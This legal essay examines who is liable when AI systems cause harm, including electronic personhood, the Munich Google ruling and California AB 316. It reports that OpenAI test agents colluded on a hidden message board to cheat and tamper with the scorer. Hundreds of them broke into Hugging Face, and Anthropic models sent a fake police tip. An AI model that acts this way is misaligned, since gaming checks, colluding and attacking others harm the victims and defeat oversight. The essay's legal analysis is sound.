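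The jury's figures are a judgement, and another jury might have given Tesla 20 percent or 50. If the appeals court rules that Florida law didn't require the extra safeguards, Tesla will owe nothing, even though what it and McGee did in 2019 won't have changed. Similarly, Vasquez's conviction establishes that she endangered someone, but not that she deserved more blame than the managers who left her alone in the car.

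## Legal personality for AI systems as an alternative

In both the Tempe and Key Largo cases, people argued about how to divide responsibility between the driver and the company. Nobody could sue the car, because the law treats a car as a thing, which can't owe money. If AI systems had legal personality, a victim could sue the system and collect from assets or insurance in its name.

The Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, discusses legal personality for AI systems in *AI and the Law* (2025). Lawyers often describe legal personality as a bundle of rights and obligations, which can include owning property, making contracts, and suing and being sued. The bundle varies between kinds of legal person. Temples in India and a river in New Zealand have some form of legal personality, so it does not require the ability to think.

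Novelli likewise separates this practical use of legal personality from the constitutional protection of human freedoms. An AI system could own a bank account without having a right to bodily integrity or freedom of religion. It could also be a dependent legal person, which acts only through somebody else, as a company does.

Under a scheme like Novelli's, someone would enter the delivery robot in a public register before it was put into use. The register would show how much money was available to cover claims against it, and a certificate would describe its autonomy and error rate. The companies that build and use the robot would pay into its account or insure it. The injured pedestrian would sue the robot, a representative would defend the claim, and if she won, the money would come from the account or the insurer. A system that earns money, such as trading software, might add some of its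 profits to its account.

### "Electronic persons", from the 2016 draft to the 2020 rejection

The European Parliament asked the Commission, in paragraph 59(f) of its 2017 resolution, to consider making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons responsible for making good any damage they may cause". This was the last of six options, and the other five could have achieved much of the same effect. One would have limited the liability of makers, owners and users who paid into a compensation fund or jointly bought insurance. Another would have given each robot a registration number linking it to its fund, so that a victim could find the fund without the robot being a legal person.

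An earlier draft went further and proposed electronic persons "with specific rights and obligations", as quoted in *European Civil Law Rules in Robotics* (Nevejans, 2016), a study for Parliament's legal affairs committee. The adopted text dropped those words and added "in the long run". Under the draft, other parties' responsibility should also fall as a robot's autonomy or capacity to learn grew, whereas under the adopted text the trainer's responsibility should rise. By 2017, Parliament had therefore retreated from the idea that responsibility passes from people to a machine as it becomes more capable.

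Nevejans rejected electronic personality, arguing that a company can act in law only because human beings act for it. If a human also acts for the robot, the electronic person is a complicated way of reaching that human and serves no purpose. If no human does, a machine without consciousness or a will of its own would have to act in law on its own, which she considered impossible. She also worried that farm robots might demand leave and care robots a salary. She thought insurance, perhaps with a fund, would compensate victims far better.

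The first half of the dilemma would also count against companies, which have human beings behind them but are still useful because they keep some assets separate and give outsiders a single party to deal with. The worry about salaries applies only if legislators grant AI systems rights of that kind. The draft's reference to "specific rights" gave her some reason to fear this, but the wording that Parliament adopted gave her much less.

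In March 2018 Nevejans wrote an open letter asking the Commission not to create electronic persons, according to RENFORCE Blog's *Legal Status of Robots* (2018). Euronews (2018) reported in April that more than 150 experts in fields including robotics, law and medicine had signed, and by 8 June the letter had 257 signatories. They called the proposal "ideological and nonsensical and non-pragmatic" and thought science fiction had distorted Parliament's picture of robots. They argued that a status modelled on human beings would give robots rights that conflicted with human rights law. According to UP Magazine, they also rejected the company as a model because a legal person implies that natural persons represent and direct it. The letter largely repeats the arguments of the 2016 study, but its many signatures show wide agreement among experts.

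Bertolini considers such criticism misplaced, because Parliament was proposing a technical legal device and made no claim about what robots are. Legislators gave companies legal personality for practical reasons, such as identifying them, separating their assets from their members' and taxing them differently. He thinks electronic personality should be judged the same way, by whether it works better than the alternatives.

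There was also doubt about whether the EU had the power to create electronic persons. The legal scholar Sybe de Vries raised this doubt at a seminar in Utrecht, according to RENFORCE Blog, and Novelli notes a view that each member state decides who counts as a person. If so, a robot could be a legal person in Estonia but not in Finland.

In its 2020 resolution on civil liability, the European Parliament dismissed legal personality for AI systems as unnecessary. In a separate resolution on intellectual property, it objected that such personality would weaken human creators' incentives, as *Refusing to award legal personality to AI* recounts.

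### One defendant, but what must the victim prove?

*Refusing to award legal personality to AI* argues that an AI system needs no conscience to be a legal person, because humans would run a "digital person" just as they run companies. A victim would benefit from having a single local defendant. The law could then treat digital persons differently in each field, such as tax or employment, as it does with companies.

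The article concedes that people could use personality to escape liability, perhaps with self-driving cars or in military operations, and that it should perhaps not be available in those cases. This concession is large because a delivery robot resembles a self-driving car, so the pedestrian might lose the benefit the article promises. The law could also give her a single defendant without creating an electronic person, by making one operator liable.

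Legal personality looks more useful when everyone has been careful. The Law Commission describes a case in which a developer has fully tested an AI system but missed a bias in its training data. People reasonably follow the system's output, and somebody is harmed. Under a fault rule, the victim may have no claim against any of them. If the system were a legal person, it could owe the compensation itself.

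But making the AI system the defendant doesn't settle what the victim must prove. *AI and the Law* asks whether a court should compare an AI system with a reasonable professional when the system may be better than a human at some things and worse at others. If a reasonable doctor would have made the same mistake, the victim could lose against the system too. If the system must pay regardless of fault, the victim wins because liability is strict, and the law could impose strict liability on the hospital instead.

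Novelli expects legal personality to make causation easier to prove, because the harmful act would be attributed to the AI system itself. However, he would use the system's own assets mainly for accidents that result from its autonomy, and keep ordinary liability for human negligence. Someone would still have to show that the failure was wholly the machine's, which he admits may be difficult. In the €100,000 example, one of four careless acts by companies caused the accident, so the robot's fund might not cover it, and the pedestrian would then have to trace the cause. Novelli also accepts that an ordinary strict liability rule might be enough if purely autonomous accidents proved rare.

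### A robot with €50,000 that causes €1 million of harm

An AI system has no money until people give it some or let it keep what it earns. Suppose the delivery robot is a legal person with €50,000 in its account, and it causes a bus collision in which ten passengers lose €100,000 each. If the passengers can claim only from the robot, each receives €5,000.

| Who can pay | Passengers receive | Passengers bear |
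|---|---|---|
| Only the robot | €50,000 | €950,000 |
| The robot and a €500,000 insurance policy | €550,000 | €450,000 |
| The robot, then a solvent owner for the rest | €1,000,000 | €0 |
| A bankrupt owner, with no separate money for the robot | €0 | €1,000,000 |

A rule that only the robot pays also gives its owner less reason to prevent accidents. If there is a 10 percent chance of such a collision each year, the expected harm is €100,000 a year, but the owner can expect to lose only €5,000. A €20,000 safety upgrade that halved the risk would prevent €50,000 of expected harm but save the owner only €2,500.

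Giving every robot its own legal personality can leave victims with less compensation. A firm with forty robots, each holding €50,000, has set aside €2 million, but the passengers can recover only the €50,000 held by the robot that caused the collision. If the firm had kept the €2 million and been liable itself, it could have paid them in full.

In *Robot Liability* (Oxford Law Blogs, 2018), Gerhard Wagner, a professor of private law in Berlin, objects to electronic personality in general because it would shield manufacturers and users much as a company shields its shareholders and managers. Wagner thinks compulsory insurance would be more efficient than requiring each robot to hold its own funds, but insurance would still protect the people behind the robot from any loss above the policy limit. He argues that legislators who want such a limit should debate it openly instead of hiding it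 behind electronic personality, and Parliament's 2020 draft did set its caps openly.

This shift of risk to victims would leave much weaker incentives to take care than a rule that made the owner pay for all the damage. But Wagner goes too far in claiming that it "would destroy any incentives". The owner could still lose the €50,000 and some customers, and an insurer could charge more for a dangerous robot.

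The cap also comes from making only the robot liable. Legislators could instead let the passengers claim from the robot first and its owner afterwards. A separate fund would then help them if the owner went bankrupt, because the owner's other creditors couldn't take the money. Novelli sees this protection as one of the main attractions of personality. Compulsory insurance can also provide it, without anyone having to decide which machines are persons.

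Owners can already limit their losses by putting a robot into a separate company. Under English law, that company must register, name its directors and the people with significant control over it, and file annual accounts. *AI and the Law* suggests that AI systems with owners would probably need similar rules. Without them, an electronic person could protect its owner as well as a company does, but victims would have less information about who the owner is.

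### When personality might become the better tool

Bertolini prefers strict liability and insurance for now, but he leaves open whether legal personality could help in other areas, such as capital markets and intellectual property.

Wagner (2019) notes in *Robot, Inc* that earlier technologies, such as railways and motor vehicles, also forced liability law to change. He expects AI to unsettle the division of responsibility between those who make and supply products and those who own and use them. Bertolini cites the article on how legal personality separates one set of assets from another. This separation helps victims when it protects a compensation fund and harms them when it protects the owner.

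In his 2018 objection, Wagner assumed that manufacturers would sell robots as sealed packages of hardware and software. The manufacturer then controls how the whole fleet behaves, and product liability can deal with most accidents. If users assemble robots from separate products or alter their safety features, he thinks it would be unacceptable to make the victim find out which part failed. An electronic person could then serve as the victim's single point of contact. Its insurer would pay the victim and bear the risk of not recovering the money from the hardware maker, the programmer or the user.

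An AI agent that a customer assembles from one company's model and another company's tools is closer to this situation than a sealed robot is. But Wagner's scheme relies mostly on the insurer, and legislators could require the customer to insure the agent without making it a legal person.

The Law Commission took no position on whether AI systems should have legal personality. Its paper lists three possible benefits: filling gaps in liability, encouraging innovation by separating developers from the risk, and giving AI systems themselves a reason to avoid harm. The third depends on how a system works, because taking its money deters harm only if the system, or someone who controls it, responds to the loss. The paper also describes the danger of "liability shields" and the difficulty of giving AI systems funds that claimants can reach. In 2025, it was not clear to the Commission that any AI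 system was advanced enough to warrant personality, but it expected the option to attract more attention as the technology improved.

### What refusing personality guarantees

As long as AI systems have no legal personality, by definition only a human, a company or some other existing legal person can be liable for what they do. This doesn't guarantee that anyone will be liable. For example, if nobody was careless in building a student's homemade robot, a neighbour it injures may have nobody to sue.

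Granting an AI system legal personality wouldn't show that people had stopped being responsible for what it does. An engineer who carelessly changed a robot's braking threshold would be just as careless if the robot were a legal person. Legislators would only have to decide whether the victim could still sue the engineer's employer.

A liable company might not have a human in charge of it. Bayern (2019) argues in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?* that modern business statutes, particularly those for limited liability companies, can already give software the basic capabilities of a legal person, such as owning property and making contracts. Critics reply that courts would find a way to prevent this, and Bayern disputes their reasons. If he is right, refusing to create electronic persons would not stop someone from setting up a company run by software. Nevejans's premise that a human being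 always stands behind a legal person would then be true of most companies but not all. A victim who won a case against a company with no human behind it could collect only what the company owned or its insurance covered.

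## Systems that act outside their instructions or have no known operator

If a victim knows which company ran an AI system, it may not matter that nobody at the company wanted what the system did. In January 2026, a Google search for Verlagshaus24, a German publisher's online shop, together with the German word for "scam" produced an AI Overview, a summary that Google's AI writes and Google shows with the search results. The overview answered yes, said the company was known for dubious business practices, linked the shop to unrelated firms, and warned about subscription traps. Nobody at Google had written the text or asked for it.

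### A summary that nobody wrote

The publishers asked a court to stop Google from repeating these claims. On 28 May, Munich Regional Court I (2026) granted most of what they wanted, holding that the summary was Google's own statement. Google had argued that a search engine only displays what others have published. If so, German law would have required it to act only after someone pointed out an obvious violation.

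The court disagreed because the summary had its own wording and structure and made claims that none of the linked pages contained. The first source it listed, a law firm's article, never mentioned the publishers. The court added that Google had introduced the AI and that only Google could influence its algorithms. Excusing Google would also have left the publishers without adequate protection, because they couldn't have sued the linked websites over a statement those websites never made.

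This last reason belongs to the normative form of the claim, since under it Google is responsible partly because nobody else would be. The reason about control is stronger, because Google can compare a summary with its source pages but can't investigate every website it links to.

Google also argued that users know they should check what an AI writes. The court replied that a speaker remains liable for a false statement even if readers could disprove it, as German courts already hold for newspaper front pages. The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026) quotes Google as saying that its overviews are designed to "reflect" information that already exists on the web, but the overview in this case invented a connection between companies.

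The court treated the accusation as Google's own statement without looking for a human who believed it. According to PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich*, the court described the harshest passage as the result of an algorithm, not anybody's conviction, and therefore gave Google's freedom of expression less weight.

The ruling is a preliminary order to stop and does not require Google to compensate the publishers. Each violation carries a fine of up to €250,000. If the court can't collect a fine, it can order the detention of members of Google's management, so a person could be held responsible for disobeying the order, though not for the original summary. In June, So (2026) reported in *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* that Google was set to appeal.

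The court also left open whether Google has to check a summary before anyone complains. The publishers had complained on 2 February. Google replied that it couldn't process complaints sent to that email address, and a similar summary still appeared eight days later. Someone whose reputation suffers before she knows about the summary might have a weaker case.

Schneier (2026), in *AI and Liability*, defends the principle that an AI agent acts for whoever deploys it, so a company should answer for its agents as it would for human employees. He calculates that Google could be producing 16,000 erroneous summaries a second, based on a 10 percent error rate and 5 trillion searches a year. That assumes every search produces a summary, so the real figure must be lower. But even a hundredth of it would be 160 a second, far too many for people to review, so Google's responsibility has to rest on its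 decision to offer the summaries and its control over how they work.

### California's ban on blaming the AI

Air Canada argued unsuccessfully that its chatbot was a "separate legal entity" responsible for its own actions. California has now barred a similar defence by statute, and the European Parliament's 2020 draft would have barred it for operators.

The statute, Assembly Bill 316, took effect on 1 January 2026. Under it, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly harmed the plaintiff may not argue that the system caused the harm autonomously. The Assembly's final vote was 78 to 0, according to LegiScan's *CA AB316*. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* lists the technology association TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce as opponents.

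The statute's ban, which the law firm Baker Botts calls "narrow but targeted", removes a defence but does not create a new claim. The plaintiff must therefore still rely on other law, such as California's general rule that people are responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care. According to FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, defendants can also still present evidence about causation, what they could have foreseen, and the fault of others.

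Suppose the delivery robot had broken the pedestrian's wrist in San Francisco. The delivery firm could not use the robot's own decision to cross as a defence. But it could argue that nobody could have foreseen the robot mistaking an illuminated advertisement for a green light, or that the developer's update was to blame. The foreseeability argument may rest on the same evidence as the forbidden autonomy defence, because a system that chooses its own actions is harder to predict. Courts will have to decide when a defendant is only rewording that defence. If they accept evidence that nobody could predict the exact failure, the statute will have little effect.

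### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had not told them to attack anyone. Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, and a researcher from the safety group Redwood Research then spent a total of six days at OpenAI investigating how the agents had behaved. They published their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

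About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had placed in separate test environments used an unauthorised message board to help each other cheat, according to Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the investigation, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. About 700 of them joined the attack. In their reasoning, they most often said they joined to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, so that they could trick it or tamper with it.

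The number of agents makes the events hard to reconstruct. One agent set up the message board, another took over much of the research into cheating, and hundreds copied what others had found. But a court wouldn't need to know which agent did what to decide whether OpenAI was careless, so the difficulty matters less for liability than it would if the agents had belonged to different companies.

| Question | What is reasonably clear | What remains in dispute or unknown |
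|---|---|---|
| Did a human contribute? | People at OpenAI chose the models, the tasks and the test environment | Who made the most important decisions |
| Can anyone trace them? | OpenAI publicly identified the agents as its own | Which individuals were responsible for the test's safety |
| Is someone liable? | California has sued OpenAI | Whether OpenAI broke the law |
| Was anyone supervising? | OpenAI says it learned of the attack from Hugging Face | Whether it had ignored or missed earlier signs |
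| Does anyone deserve blame? | No known person ordered the attack | Whether anyone knowingly took an unreasonable risk |

The investigators can't settle the question about supervision, because their agreement with OpenAI excluded assessing how effective its safeguards were. They had about 1,300 agent transcripts, nearly all from 7 to 13 July. Greenblatt notes that, according to OpenAI, agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May. If someone at OpenAI noticed the boards at the time, this would be strong evidence that the company could have foreseen the problem, but OpenAI's account doesn't establish that anyone did.

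METR had already called on AI companies to log such incidents and investigate the most serious ones in depth, ideally with independent researchers conducting or reviewing the work (The Decoder, *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*). An investigation that covers safeguards and staff decisions would reveal more about human responsibility than one limited to the agents' behaviour.

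### California's case against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names two OpenAI entities and "Does 1-100", placeholders for defendants whom the state may identify later. California lawsuits often include such placeholders. They suit this one well because the state has identified the company but not everyone who might share the responsibility.

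The state mainly argues that OpenAI misled the public about its safety measures and that the company's testing is a public nuisance, a legal category for things that endanger or disturb the community at large, such as pollution. Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The state is also seeking civil penalties. None of these remedies would directly compensate Hugging Face, which would need its own claim.

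The state calls the testing a nuisance so that it can focus on a continuing danger and doesn't have to connect each agent to a particular loss. It alleges that OpenAI knew its models could behave destructively, deliberately removed protections while testing them, and used an environment with known kinds of weakness. On this account, the attack was "entirely foreseeable". The state also alleges that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

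California has not yet proved these allegations, but if it does, they would undercut much of Matthias's argument about machines that nobody can predict. A company that tests a skilled hacking system in a poorly secured environment can know that the system might get out without foreseeing how. The figure of 80, however, could include anything from a brief, harmless lapse to a serious attack.

OpenAI replied that the lawsuit appears to single it out for a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified, and pointed to the reports it had published and the safeguards it had strengthened. The stronger safeguards are relevant to whether there is still a danger that a judge needs to stop. The argument about other laboratories is weaker, because a problem every laboratory knows about is easier to foresee.

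The two sides also disagree about how much OpenAI has disclosed. Bonta announced a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena in late September, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). His complaint accuses OpenAI of responding with public material, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively. If a state with subpoena powers struggles to get the records, an ordinary victim would probably find it even harder.

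The European Commission is looking into reported incidents involving agents from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Jahangir. The AI Office could ask for information or impose fines, but it couldn't award damages to a company that an agent had attacked.

### The American debate on rogue agents

By October 2026, American politicians were arguing about whether existing law could deal with such agents. According to Bloomberg reporting summarised in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, the former White House adviser on AI, argued that existing liability law works better than new rules. Bessent told Congress that the best guarantee of safety is that creators "are liable for what they build and generate".

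Whether creators are liable depends on which law applies. The main American hacking statute requires proof of intent. The agents at OpenAI reasoned about attacking Hugging Face, but nobody can prosecute an agent. Prosecutors could charge the people who set up the test, but no evidence has emerged that any of them intended an attack. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said his company strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent.

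Stanciuc also quotes a warning from Gabriel Weil, who teaches law at the University of Houston, that an agent might do something criminal by human standards, "and yet no one could be liable under current law". The warning is convincing for laws that require intent, but it doesn't apply to every rogue agent, because a victim can still sue a careless developer or user without proving that either intended the harm. The gap in liability appears when everyone was careful, or when the victim can't prove that someone was careless. It is also unclear whether a court would blame the company that built a model or the business that used it.

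Two proposals in Congress would clarify when developers are liable. A bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make developers liable if they failed to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking skills. Representative Lori Trahan's draft would make developers liable for harm even if they had taken reasonable care. The table applies these rules to an agent that breaks into a company without being told to.

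| Situation | Ordinary fault-based law | Hawley and Murphy | Trahan |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer set no reasonable limits on hacking | Developer may be liable, if the victim proves carelessness | Developer is liable | Developer is liable |
| The developer was careful, but the user was not | User may be liable | Developer is not liable under the bill | Developer is liable |
| Everyone was careful | Probably nobody | Developer is not liable under the bill | Developer is liable |
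| Nobody knows whose model it was | Nobody the victim can sue | Nobody the victim can sue | Nobody the victim can sue |

Trahan's draft most completely closes the gap that Weil describes, but it makes careful developers pay for what careless customers do. Neither proposal helps in the last row. To help with that problem, the White House's Super Intelligence Force told AI companies on 9 October to report incidents with their models and repair any harm. It did so after Anthropic disclosed that its models had sent a fake tip to the police during testing. If Anthropic had kept quiet, the police might never have learned that an AI system had sent the tip.

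### When nobody knows who runs the agent

On 16 July, Hugging Face disclosed an attack "by an autonomous AI agent" without knowing who was responsible, and five days later OpenAI announced that its models had carried it out, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Hugging Face had already reported the intrusion to the police. It was fortunate that the agents belonged to a large company that had detailed records and was willing to identify itself.

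Suppose, in a harder case, that someone downloads an openly released model, removes its safeguards, rents a server under a false name and tells the model to make money. The model breaks into a dental practice's computers, and the practice spends €40,000 on repairs. As with the stranger who hacks the delivery robot, a human is responsible, and the only problem is tracing them. An agent identifier wouldn't help if the user never registered the agent.

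The practice could still pursue others.

| Who | On what ground | What the practice might get | When this fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosting company | It kept the agent running after a clear warning | A shutdown, customer records, and perhaps compensation for later damage | The user runs the model on a computer at home |
| Payment service | It holds records of who paid for the server | A name, probably through a court order | The user paid with a stolen card |
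| Original developer | It released the model carelessly | Compensation | The developer took reasonable care, or could not have foreseen this use |

The hosting company has the most practical power, because it can switch the server off. Under German law, it might also be responsible for helping to stop the agent. Munich Regional Court I explained in the Google case that someone who knowingly supports another person's violation can be required to help end it if she has the legal means. But courts have generally required companies that host other people's content to act only once they know about a violation. It is uncertain how far those rules extend to a server that runs an agent.

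Suppose the host must act within a day of a warning. If €30,000 of the damage happens before the practice complains, and another €10,000 happens because the host ignores the complaint for a week, the practice might recover €10,000 from the host. Recovering the other €30,000 would depend on finding the user or proving a case against the developer.

A payment service is more useful as a source of evidence than as a defendant. It didn't choose the model or run the server, and an ordinary €20 payment gives it no reason to suspect anything. Making it pay for the dentist's losses would be hard to justify unless it had kept serving a customer it knew was an attacker.

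The case against the developer is the hardest to judge. The court in Munich held Google responsible because Google offered the AI and controlled its algorithms. Someone who publishes a model for anybody to download loses that control, since users can change their own copies. But the court also worried about leaving victims without protection, and that concern supports holding the developer liable, because the dental practice may have nobody else to sue. It can justify a compensation fund, but it doesn't justify making a careful developer pay for a stranger's crime.

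If the developer knew, however, that its model was unusually good at hacking and released it without considering how criminals might use it, the practice could argue under national law that the release was careless. Care before release is especially important because the developer can't recall copies that others have downloaded. The EU product directive would help the practice less, because it excludes open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity and companies can't claim under it. Under AB 316, the developer could not blame the model's autonomy, but it could present evidence that the user had removed the safeguards.

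### An agent that outlives its owner's attention

An agent's owner may be known but impossible to reach. In another hypothetical case, a man sets up an agent to chase unpaid invoices for his small business, pays €600 in advance for two and a half years of server time, and dies a few weeks later. In the tenth month, the agent starts demanding money from people who never owed him anything, and one of them pays €900.

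She can trace the owner through the host, so anonymity is no longer the problem. She might claim against the dead owner's estate, arguing that he was careless to leave an agent running with no end date and nobody to check on it. But his heirs may already have divided the estate, and it would be harsh to blame them for an agent they had never heard of. The host could stop the agent after a complaint, but the €400 left on the account wouldn't cover her loss even if a court awarded it to her.

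If the agent earns enough to pay for its own server, the host keeps getting paid and has no reason to notice that its customer has gone. Requiring someone to confirm every few months that an agent is still wanted would solve much of this problem at little expense. It would not help with an agent running on a privately controlled computer that the owner forgot to turn off.

### Harm between agents of different owners

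The Hugging Face incident shows that agents can coordinate an attack that nobody ordered, but all of them belonged to OpenAI. Responsibility would be much harder to assign if the agents had belonged to many people and each had done something harmless on its own.

Suppose a hundred people use shopping agents, and the agents learn from each other that a small shop sometimes lowers its prices when they check often. Each agent begins to send the shop's website 50 requests a minute. The website can handle 2,000 requests a minute, but it now receives 5,000 and stops working for a weekend.

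All 100 owners contributed to the site's failure, and the shop might be able to trace them all. But the site would still have failed without any one owner's agent, because the other 99 would have sent 4,950 requests a minute, so no owner's conduct passes the "but for" test of causation. Legal systems have exceptions for harms with more causes than were necessary, but the shop would still have to show that the owners were careless, and asking an agent to find a good price is not careless. Even if a court made the owners share a €10,000 loss equally, the shop would have to collect €100 from each of them.

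The shop would do better to look for something the agents have in common. If 90 of them run on one company's software, the site would have stayed up without that company's agents, because the other ten would have sent only 500 requests a minute. The company therefore meets the test, unlike its customers, and it could have limited how often its agents contact a website. But if ten companies each supply ten of the agents, removing any one company's agents still leaves 4,500 requests a minute, so each company can say, as the owners can, that the site would have gone down anyway.
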